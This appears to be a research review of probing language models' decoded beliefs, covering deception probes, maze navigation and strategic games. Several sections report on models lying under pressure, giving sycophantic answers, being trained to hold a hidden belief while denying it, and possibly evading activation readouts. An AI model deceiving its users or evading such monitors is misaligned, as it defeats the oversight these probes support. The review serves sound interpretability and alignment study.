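If the probe and the baseline are equally accurate, the probe's accuracy is not evidence about the model. The model may still have the belief, since the answer may be so obvious from the text that the model and the baseline both get it right.

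Some experiments withhold clues that a probe could use in place of what it is meant to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to train a probe to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether a statement was false. They used identical statements that came after instructions to be either honest or deceptive. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement, so the training data included "The blue whale is the…" but not the word that would have made the sentence true or false.

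Without such precautions, perfect scores can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the dishonest answers in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. For folders, the tester could include cases where the easy clue is misleading, such as a folder that nobody has opened for years but that a program needs every night.

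### New topics and new wording

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes trained on one task generally fail on another, and that the directions learned on different tasks are nearly perpendicular. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, however, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on.

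The same probes did badly on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user had claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. The truth probes detected these lies with an AUROC of only about 0.55. This is worrying for the decoded-belief test, because we particularly want to know what an assistant believes when it is telling its user what they want to hear.

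However, a probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed that the earlier probes had missed. Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary angle between two truth directions is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer, because it counts thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. A measure that gives those dimensions less weight explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary angle explained 56%. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weaker evidence of separate "truths" than they seem. But the better measure compares two trained probes, so a tester needs labelled examples from the new situation before using it.

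Probes are also less accurate on harder questions. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes were almost perfect when the list had two cities. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on longer lists scored 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The researchers didn't examine whether the models could answer these questions, so some of the low scores may be due to the model having no firm belief for the probe to find.

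Even the framing of the prompt affects how well a probe works. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two cases were almost perpendicular, and probes trained on bare statements performed much worse in some layers when the question was added. To test an assistant that is cleaning up a laptop, a tester should therefore collect training activations during similar tasks rather than from a true-or-false quiz.

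Haller and colleagues tested smaller changes of wording. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models after adding typos, reversing the order of clauses or translating the statements into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Accuracy fell as the wording became less like ordinary English text, and translation lowered it more than the text's unfamiliarity to the model would predict. Larger models were not more robust, and Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline. Because Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, they attribute the decline to the models' representations and not just to a mismatch between training and testing. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly.

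### Lies the probe has not seen

Research on deception gives some of the clearest error rates. Deception probes estimate whether a model is lying, while the decoded-belief test requires probes that estimate what the model believes about the world. But both kinds of probe have to work in situations their designers did not foresee.

Natarajan and colleagues tested a standard deception probe on ten sets of conversations with Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984, in a game where the prompt told the model to lie, to 0.374, in conversations where pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew. Probes trained on examples from the same set they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations nearly always contained the information needed to detect deception, and the difficulty was knowing which examples to train on.

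Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of which pair of "be honest" and "be deceptive" instructions to use in the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. The best single probe they could select in advance raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each set afterwards would have raised it to 0.797.

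The standard probe also raised false alarms, often on harmless fiction. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully when asked about known software faults in the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying. Ying and colleagues found a similar problem with prompts that told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained in this setting scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, getting most of them backwards.

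Goyal and colleagues measured the drop more directly. With full access and the most data, their probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new types. Extra training data often slightly lowered the scores on new types, perhaps because it tuned the probes more closely to one type of lie. Some of the new lies came from models responding to users with harmful intentions. Cooney and colleagues found wrong labels in earlier data of this kind, so labeling errors may explain part of the drop.

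To get more trustworthy labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model assumes its user is a woman and chooses feminine word endings when translating into French, but if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no. The researchers looked for signs of the belief in the models' written reasoning and tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief would matter. They then compared three detectors on these trained lies and on lies that ordinary models told because a prompt instructed or encouraged them to. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

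| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer itself still ranked trained lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its yes-or-no classifications were almost useless. This is probably because Cooney and colleagues set the cut-off so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers, and the scores apparently shifted in the new setting. A probe that outputs credences could fail in the same way, ranking folders in roughly the right order but assigning them the wrong probabilities.

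Mistakes in setting the cut-off can also inflate published results. An earlier study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how that study's released code set the cut-off. When they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, each with its own probes, the probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models. Nobody has shown the same for trained lies. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also warns that training can produce a model that evades a readout of its activations.

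A probe for one concrete fact has an easier task than a universal lie detector, because the tester can train it on the kind of decision being tested. Okcu and colleagues trained probes this way for the position, key and door in their grid world. But the decisions of a real assistant that most need explaining are often unusual, so there are few similar examples to train on.

### Asking the model as a cross-check

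A tester can also ask the model for a probability and compare it with the probe's reading. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied how much such answers reveal. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about what to do or whether to accept a bet.

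Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β are constants for each type of question. If the model's answers all reflect one belief, then z inferred from some of them should predict the rest. For the most capable models it did, ranking about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. One stated probability was enough to recover over 90% of this predictive power above chance. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative.

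This is good evidence that capable models' stated probabilities put cases in the right order, but weaker evidence that a stated 0.95 means 0.95, because Smolin and Wilder used the stated probabilities to fix the scale of z. They tested the scale separately by presenting the same choice in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as costs for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. The strongest model they examined in detail switched its decision close to the intended probability each time. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the presentation, and often needed a stronger belief before betting.

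The timing of the question also matters. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times before asking for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning it had just written. A tester checking a probe should therefore copy the conversation up to the point where the probe is read and ask the question in the copy, so that it doesn't disturb the original.

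Yamin and colleagues found other reasons for caution in their medical experiments. A patient's overall probability of heart disease should equal the average of the probabilities with and without another attribute, weighted by how likely the patient is to have or lack it. The models usually broke this rule by more than a simple statistical model did. Their decisions also still contained information missing from their stated probabilities, even after the researchers adjusted those probabilities to match the true frequencies.

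A mismatch between what a model states and what it does can also come from bad decision-making. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models enough data to work out the correct probability, then asked separately for a probability and a decision with stated costs. To find the source of the mismatches, they also tested GPT-5.5 after telling it the probability. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the best action, so its remaining mismatches in the main experiment probably arose because it acted on a different belief from the one it reported. Without reasoning, it chose the best action only 87 to 90% of the time, even when told the probability.

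Training can widen the gap between a model's stated beliefs and its decisions. When Sun and colleagues rewarded some models only for good decisions, the models' decisions improved without a corresponding improvement in the probabilities they stated. An assistant trained only on results might similarly state beliefs that reveal little about its choices.

Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.6 that a folder is unused, while the assistant states 0.99. If the tester can collect many similar cases, they can decide between the two by running Yamin and colleagues' first check once on the stated probabilities and once on the probe's readings. If the assistant's choices contain information about the folders that is missing from its stated probabilities but not from the probe's readings, the readings are the better summary of what the choices were based on.

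## Does a model's route through a grid fit the map decoded from it?

Mazes suit the decoded-belief test because a computer can work out the best move on any map, whether or not the map is accurate. Raghu Arghal, Fade Chen and colleagues ran a maze experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asking a language model to find its way through small grids. They used a probe to decode the model's picture of each grid from its activations, then checked whether its moves were the best ones on the decoded map. On average, over half of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best ones on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from imperfect beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal. That may be right, but a probe that misread the model's beliefs could produce similar numbers.

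### How the model gets around

The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI. It received each grid as text, with one symbol per cell for walls, open spaces, the goal and its own position. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it moved one cell at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and their wall density ranged from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no loops). The researchers generated 10 grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran the model 10 times on each grid.

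In open rooms, all of the model's moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest route to the goal. In the loop-free mazes, 66.6% were. The model did about equally well when the researchers rotated or mirrored the grids, which they take as a sign that it responds to the layout and not to incidental features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original grids were random. A habit of drifting to the right, for example, would have helped on about as many original grids as mirrored ones, so comparing the two sets would not have revealed it.

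The model was also distracted by useless keys. In one variant, the grid contained a key but no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it, the model took that route 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from games that keys matter. If so, it has a false belief about what keys are for, and a probe that decodes only the positions of objects would miss that belief. A tester would see a correct map and a wrong move, and would attribute the error to the model's goals or reasoning.

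### Decoding the map

The probe reads the activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. The main results use layer 15. The researchers add a cell's coordinates to the activations, and the probe classifies that cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or outside the grid. They repeat this for every cell to produce a map.

A probe made from a small neural network classified around 70% of cells correctly, with a peak of about 75% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe managed between 20% and 39%, depending on the size of the grid. The researchers infer that the model encodes the map in a nonlinear way, but their linear probe could hardly have succeeded. Its score for "the goal is at (x, y)" has the form

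w·h + ax + by + c,

where h stands for the activations and the other letters, apart from x and y, are fixed after training. Only w·h changes from grid to grid, and it is the same for every cell in a grid. The score therefore favours one cell over another by the same amount in every grid, wherever the goal is. Even if the activations contained the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers, this probe could not use them to pick out the right cell. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer comparison.

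Part of the 70% figure may come from the layout of the grids. The outer ring is all wall in the prompt's example grids. If that holds for every grid, a probe could get 24 of the 49 cells in a 7×7 grid right from the coordinates alone.

The decoded maps nearly always include the goal and the agent, but they are imprecise. On 15×15 grids, the probe labelled the true goal cell as a goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the cells it labelled as goals were correct, which works out to about 12 labelled cells per grid. The probe also missed between 17% and 33% of walls, depending on grid size.

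Arghal and colleagues took the most probable cell for the agent as its position, and did the same for the goal. According to the chart on their conference poster, this cell was exactly right 83% of the time for the agent and 80% for the goal on 7×7 grids. On 15×15 grids, it was right 40% and 20% of the time. The errors averaged less than two steps.

### What changes after the model reasons

At the end of the model's reasoning, just before it gave its move, the probe decoded 60% of cells correctly, down from 75% in the earlier decoding. It identified the goal cell 56% of the time, down from 83%, and the agent's cell 55% of the time, down from 85%.

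Other information became easier to decode after reasoning. The average error of a probe for the distance to the goal fell from 3.2 steps to 2.7. Arghal and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the model's next ten moves from the same three tokens. It predicted all ten at once, because a decoder that predicted one move at a time could have produced a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier guesses. Its accuracy on the first move rose from 40% before reasoning to 54% after. Accuracy fell for longer stretches, with the first four moves all correct in 13% of cases before reasoning and 9% after. The researchers think reasoning shifts what the model's activations represent from the general layout towards the next move.

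Random guessing would predict all four moves correctly only 0.4% of the time, but this baseline is too easy to beat. Routes often run straight for several cells and rarely double back, so a decoder could do better than chance by learning to guess "right, right, right, right" without reading any plan.

The decoder identified the model's move only 54% of the time, even though, as the researchers point out, the model has nearly settled on its move by the end of its reasoning. So when a probe of three tokens at one layer fails to find something, the information may well be elsewhere in the model. The same could be true of the map, because the grid is still in the prompt and the model can attend to it without copying it into the last few tokens.

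The comparison between map and move uses the map decoded before the model reasons. The model may correct a misreading of the grid while reasoning, so its move may reflect a different map from the one decoded. A map decoded after reasoning would be closer in time to the action, but the probe decodes that map less accurately.

### Which map do the moves fit?

For every move, the researchers worked out the optimal moves twice, once on the true map and once on the decoded map. They also calculated the recovery rate, which is the share of mistakes on the true map that are optimal on the decoded one. These were the results:

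| Grids | Moves optimal on the true map | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
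| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and the recovery rate was 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's actions are broadly consistent with its internal map. They attribute a substantial fraction of its failures to inaccurate or fuzzy beliefs, particularly on grids that are small to medium-sized or have few walls. The density figures support this, but the size figures only partly support it, because the two smallest sizes have the lowest recovery rates. The 7×7 rate is also based on very few moves, because only 2.7% of moves at that size were mistakes.

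If the model chose its moves using the decoded map, they should fit that map better than the true one. In ten of the eleven rows they fit the true map better, and at density 0.4, the exception, the decoded map fits better by only about one percentage point. The researchers suggest that the decoded map does worse because they reduced the likely positions of the agent and the goal to a single cell each. This is reasonable, but it also undermines the recovery rate, because a probe that puts the goal in the wrong cell can make a bad move look good as easily as it makes a good move look bad.

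### Sorting the moves into four groups

A more informative summary would show how many moves were optimal on both maps, on only one, or on neither. The paper describes its agreement column as the share of moves that are optimal on both maps. But in nine of the eleven rows, the agreement figure is larger than the share of moves that are optimal on the decoded map, which is impossible under that description. We can instead approximate the breakdown from the other figures.

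On 15×15 grids, 78.7% of moves were optimal on the true map, so 21.3% were mistakes. The recovery rate was 60.1%, so about 0.601 × 21.3 = 12.8% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map, and 21.3 − 12.8 = 8.5% were optimal on neither. Since 78.5% were optimal on the decoded map, about 78.5 − 12.8 = 65.7% were optimal on both. That leaves 78.7 − 65.7 = 13.0% that were optimal only on the true map. The same steps give the figures for 7×7 grids:

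| Reconstructed share of moves | 7×7 | 15×15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal on both maps | 88.8% | 65.7% |
| Optimal only on the true map | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Optimal only on the decoded map | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Optimal on neither | 1.4% | 8.5% |

These figures are estimates from published averages, not counts of moves. The paper's "reverse recovery" rate, the share of moves suboptimal on the decoded map that are optimal on the true one, allows a rough check. It was 86.6% on 7×7 grids and 61.1% on 15×15 grids. Multiplying these rates by the shares of moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map (9.9% and 21.5%) gives 8.6% and 13.1% for the second row, very close to the figures in the table. At density 1 the two methods give very different results, 13% and 21%, so a reconstruction for those grids would not be reliable.

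The 7×7 figures count against this version of the decoded-belief test. It would fail the 9.9% of moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map, although about six in seven of those were the best possible moves in the actual grid. An agent can act against its beliefs and still make the best move by luck, but it's hard to believe that the model did this six times as often as its beliefs led it into a mistake. More likely, the model had correct beliefs about where things were and the probe decoded them incorrectly. This is clearest in the open rooms, where the model never made a mistake but the test would still have failed 5.4% of its moves.

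Arghal and colleagues attribute the decline in reverse recovery on larger and denser grids to growing uncertainty in the model's own picture of the grid. The 15×15 figures fit this account better. Moves that were optimal on only one map were split evenly between the two, as we might expect if the model's beliefs were partly wrong and the probe picked up some of the errors. But the model made about eight times as many mistakes on these grids as on 7×7 grids, so more of those mistakes could match a wrong map by coincidence.

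### How many mistakes would a random map excuse?

Suppose the agent is in an open room with the goal three cells to its right, in the same row. The only optimal move is right, but the model moves up. If we alter the map by shifting the agent and the goal one cell each in random directions, moving up becomes optimal whenever the goal ends up in a higher row than the agent. This happens if the goal shifts up and the agent doesn't (1/4 × 3/4), or if the agent shifts down and the goal stays in its row (1/4 × 1/2). The total is 5/16, so this mistake would look optimal 31% of the time under a map that contains no information about the model's beliefs.

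A recovery rate of 57.9% therefore means little until we know what rate random blurring would achieve on the same grids. That rate will depend on the layout. In an open room, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, while a maze with no loops has only one optimal move at each point. Recovery falls from 88.4% at density 0.2 to 37.4% at density 1, perhaps partly because chance matches become rarer.

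A wall missing from the decoded map can also make a mistake look sensible. *Introducing Project Telos*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, describes early runs in which the model sometimes chose to walk straight into a wall. If the probe misses that wall and the goal lies beyond it, the move looks like a reasonable step towards the goal. But the same model can make this mistake even with the right information. Okcu and colleagues give three examples in which it correctly reported that the way was blocked and went that way anyway.

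In the early runs, the model's chosen moves on two neighbouring squares pointed at each other, so an agent following them would have gone back and forth forever. No single map can justify both moves, because if the second square is closer to the goal than the first, moving back cannot also bring the agent closer. The model made each choice with no memory of the others, so it might have used a different map each time. A test that examines one move at a time could then judge both moves optimal. To catch the problem, a tester would have to compare the decoded maps and ask why they put the goal in different places on the same grid.

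A good baseline would keep the probe's typical errors but break their connection to particular decisions. For example, the tester could shuffle the errors in the decoded maps among decisions on grids of the same size and density, and recalculate the recovery rate many times. If clearly more of the model's mistakes are optimal under the real decoded maps than under the shuffled ones, the probe has picked up something specific to those decisions.

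*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that all research of this kind needs such comparisons. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. Probes can make similar errors, and sometimes extract information from untrained networks with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network. In the maze experiment, this would show how much of the map can be decoded just because the grid's text passes through the network. Arghal and colleagues have published their code, trained probes and test runs with decoded maps, so other researchers could calculate the shuffled baseline and the exact four-way table.

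Even if the recovery rate were well above the baseline, the decoded map might be a consequence of the model's choice of move rather than an explanation of it. The plan decoder found some information about the next move in the activations before the model had started to reason. Most moves head towards the goal, so a probe that learns to locate the goal can improve its guesses by reading the intended move. When the model is about to make a mistake, such a probe would tend to place the goal in the direction of the wrong move, which would make the move look as if it followed from a false belief. The researchers say they have yet to establish causal links between the decoded map and behaviour. When they replaced the activations at a single layer with those from another grid, the model's move never changed.

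### Allowing for a blurry map

On the poster, Arghal and colleagues report that the decoded maps account for even more of the model's behaviour when they consider the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of just one. This keeps some of the uncertainty that the single-cell method discards, but it can also make the test very easy to pass. Using ten positions for each gives 100 combinations of agent and goal to check instead of one. If a move passes whenever it is optimal for any combination, adding positions can raise the pass rate but never lower it, even if the extra positions are nonsense. In the paper, they call this approach rather loose because it no longer predicts a single action.

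Weighting the positions by their probabilities avoids the problem. Suppose the decoded goal is three columns to the right of the agent, with a probability of 0.5 that it is in the agent's row, 0.25 that it is one row up and 0.25 that it is one row down. If a move passes whenever it brings the agent closer to any of the three positions, only moving left fails. Now score a move +1 if it brings the agent closer to the goal and −1 if it takes the agent further away. Moving right brings the agent closer in all three cases, so its expected utility is 1. Moving up brings the agent closer only if the goal is one row up, so its expected utility is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Moving up therefore has a belief-action gap of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 and fails the test at any smaller tolerance.

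The maze probe's outputs can't be used directly in this calculation. The probe classifies each cell separately, so its probabilities for the goal need not add up to 1 over the grid, and a probe that labels 12 cells as the goal is badly calibrated. In a follow-up with the same model, Okcu and colleagues avoided the first problem by training a probe to give one probability distribution over all the cells where the agent could be.

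### When part of the grid is hidden

Every grid in these results was fully visible, so the model could have a false belief about the layout only by misreading the text it was given. The test is most useful when an AI lacks information, like the assistant that cannot tell whether anybody still needs a folder. Arghal and colleagues tried to create this situation by hiding each cell until the agent had seen it. The agent could see up to three cells away unless a wall blocked its view, and cells it had seen stayed visible. The experimenter would then know exactly what the model had been shown, and could distinguish a reasonable guess about a hidden cell from a misreading of a visible one.

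GPT-OSS-20B navigated badly. It retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Letting it reason for longer didn't help, nor did showing it its earlier reasoning. Its reasoning was almost entirely about its next step and hardly ever about its previous ones. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, avoided the walls but otherwise made the same errors. The researchers could not tell whether the models were incompetent or were not pursuing the goal, so they left hidden grids for future work. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) later found that several models often went in loops on grids of only 5×5 cells. The hidden-grid experiment would be worth repeating with a stronger model whose activations are open to researchers.

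## In games with known payoffs, do models choose the best action under their decoded beliefs?

Simple games with numbered payoffs fix two weaknesses of the maze experiment. The prompt gives the value of each outcome, and a probe can give a proper probability distribution over what the opponent will do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu, 2026) used such games. Its experiment is close to the full decoded-belief test because the tester doesn't have to guess the utility function. The models often failed to choose the action that the decoded belief favoured, although the only aim they had been given was to score points.

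### The hidden strategy

In each game, two players simultaneously choose A or B, and their choices determine how many points each gets. The prompt lists the payoffs, states that all players want to maximise their points, and gives a history of up to 30 earlier rounds. The opponent follows a fixed strategy that isn't given in the prompt, such as playing A 70% of the time. The model has to estimate that strategy from the history and reply with a single letter, without writing any reasoning first.

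Sobotka and colleagues drew each payoff at random between 0 and 10 and made all of the opponent's possible strategies equally likely. They collected 4,000 games and recorded activations from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the maze experiment, as each model produced its letter. They trained linear probes on 65% of the games to predict the opponent's strategy, and kept 20% for the final test. The probe outputs probabilities for A and B that add up to 1, so they can be used directly as q(s), where s is the opponent's next move.

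The payoffs below come from one of the paper's prompts. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.7 that the opponent will play A.

| Model's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Expected payoff at q(A) = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.7 | 9.1 | 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.32 |
| B | 8.5 | 4.2 | 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.21 |

The best response to the decoded belief is B, and a model that plays A has a belief-action gap of 7.21 − 5.32 = 1.89. The two actions are equally good when q(A) is about 0.505. Readings of 0.6 and 0.9 would therefore give the same best response, and the probe only has to place q(A) on the correct side of that threshold to identify it.

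The researchers also asked the models to state the opponent's strategy. The probes were usually more accurate than these answers, but the comparison favours the probes, which had thousands of labelled games to learn from. Asking for the "most likely" strategy could also lower a model's measured accuracy when the history is short, even if the model answers correctly. If the opponent played A in the only round so far, the single most likely strategy is to play A every time. But a probe trained to minimise its average error should learn to give A a probability of about 2/3, because many less extreme strategies could have produced the same move.

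### How much the models left on the table

Sobotka and colleagues compared each model's expected payoff with what it would have earned by always choosing the best response to its decoded belief. Switching would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, best responses to the decoded belief would achieve 96.2% of the possible improvement, whereas the model's own play closes only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play.

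The 95% figure mainly measures the probe's accuracy, not how often the models chose badly. The researchers compared the best response with the probabilities that a model gave to A and B. If a model gave the better action a probability of 0.99, switching to always choosing that action would still raise its expected payoff slightly. Switching therefore helps in nearly every game where the probe identifies the better action.

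The 34.4% is more informative about the model. A random player chooses the better of two actions with probability 1/2. A model that chooses it with probability p covers 2p − 1 of the distance from random to optimal play, so 34.4% corresponds to p ≈ 0.67, averaged over games and weighted by the points at stake. Llama 3.1 70B therefore chose the better action more often than not, but was far from reliable on a calculation that takes two multiplications per action.

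Choosing the better action often doesn't require an accurate belief about the opponent. In another of the paper's prompts, A's payoff is 4.2 or 4.4 depending on the opponent's move, while B's is 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. With independent random payoffs, half of all games have an action that is always better in this way. In the other half, an agent that always assumed the opponent was equally likely to make either move would still pick the better action about 72% of the time. Overall, it would be right in about 86% of games, compared with roughly 95% for the decoded belief.

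The same arithmetic makes it very hard to explain Llama's play by false beliefs. An agent that always assumed a 50/50 opponent and responded optimally would cover about 87% of the distance from random to optimal play, and one that responded optimally to beliefs drawn at random would cover about 76%. To score as low as Llama's 34.4%, an agent that responded optimally to its beliefs would need beliefs that favored the wrong action in about 86% of the games where beliefs mattered, weighted by the stakes. The model must have been making mistakes in getting from the payoffs to a choice.

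This makes the fail verdict unusually secure, but it also means the probe contributed little to it. Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the visible history and payoffs instead of the activations, and it estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so a tester could have reached much the same verdict without looking inside the model. The probes did clearly better than the predictor on two harder targets, the game's equilibrium strategies and which of two known types the opponent was. The predictor did no better than chance on either.

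### A preference for the letter A

Part of the explanation is simply whether the best response to the decoded belief was A or B. When it was A, Llama 3.1 70B often gave it a probability above 0.9. When it was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely, even in games where the decoded belief clearly favoured B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.93 when A is better, an average of 0.67 would mean that it gives B only about 0.41 when B is better.

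*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) had already found that changing the order of the action labels affects models' choices, and that the smaller Llama-3-8B tended to pick A when the prompt mentioned it first. Since A usually comes first, a bias toward it could come from either the letter or its position. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by listing B before A, and Llama 3.1 70B still gave extra probability to A. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt made the choices more balanced but did not consistently raise payoffs.

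A model can fail to choose the best action simply because it favors a label. In the worked example, a model that leans towards A has a positive belief-action gap even if it is trying to score as many points as it can. A tester who saw only that game might suspect a hidden motive. If A happened to give the opponent more points, for instance, the model might seem to want the opponent to do well. Swapping the labels would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model still picks A, which now has the other action's consequences, it was following the letter. A preference about outcomes becomes more plausible if the model switches to B to get the same consequences as before.

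That check would not rule out every bias. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* also found that GPT-4-Turbo tended to choose the action that could lead to the largest combined payoff, instead of the one with the highest expected payoff for itself. Changing the labels would not remove that tendency. It might be a crude rule of thumb or real concern for the other player, and the belief-action gap would be the same either way.

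### Beliefs that stop keeping up

In some of the games, the model is told that the opponent is one of two types. In one prompt, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Seeing the opponent play A should therefore multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25. Seeing B should multiply them by 0.37 / 0.72, or about 0.51. Sobotka and colleagues compared these ideal updates, on a logarithmic scale, with the round-by-round changes in the decoded belief.

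In the early rounds, the decoded belief moved in roughly the right direction and by the right amount, more reliably than the models' stated beliefs did. The correlation with ideal updating then fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In these games, the decoded belief also came to change less than the new evidence justified. The probe may cause some of this decline, because an opponent's type is almost certain after many rounds, and small errors in a probability near 0 or 1 are large errors in the odds.

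A model that updates its beliefs too slowly falls short of the evidence-relative standard, but it can still pass the decoded-belief test. The slow updating matters in practice because an opponent could exploit a model that gives too little weight to recent moves.

The researchers also tested two versions in which the opponent's type was harder to work out. In one, each type had separate strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds. In the other, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model would have to derive the strategies from them. The probes were less accurate in both versions. But when the researchers gave the payoffs in every version and measured the models' play, Llama 3.1 70B did best in the version without stated strategies, where the type was hardest to decode. There it chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, and Qwen3 32B did so 86% of the time.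 One explanation the researchers offer is that the models went straight from the history and payoffs to an action without representing a type. A test based on the decoded type could then mark good choices as wrong, as the maze test did on small grids.

### Poker and The Chameleon

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the decoding experiments in two richer games. The first is a three-player poker game with 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting, in which the probe estimates an opponent's hidden card. The second is The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the chameleon tries to blend in. If the secret word is "industrial revolution", the players might offer "factory", "steam" and "coal". One probe predicts which player is the chameleon, and another decodes what the chameleon thinks the secret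 word is.

The probes beat the models' own answers in these games too, except on the secret word. Updating deteriorated faster, and the correlation fell below half its initial value by the third turn. Presenting the two-action games as a chief executive's decisions, or The Chameleon as a hunt for a corporate spy, did not change the overall pattern.

Poker and The Chameleon are harder to use for the full test. In the two-action games, a tester can work out the best reply from the opponent's strategy and the payoffs. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on how the other players will respond, so a tester who has decoded only the model's belief about the hidden card can't fully calculate it. Similarly, the best clue in The Chameleon depends on what the other players will infer from it. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well models act on their beliefs in more complicated settings.

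### Is it the belief that drives the choice?

A critic could object that the probe reads only part of a larger representation that governs the model's choice, so the action might still fit the model's real belief. Sobotka and colleagues reply that an accurate estimate is present at the moment of choice, in a form that later parts of the network can easily read. Each of those parts starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, which is all that a linear probe does. They use "belief-action gap" to mean that the model does not use the estimate and so fails to turn available information into a good action.

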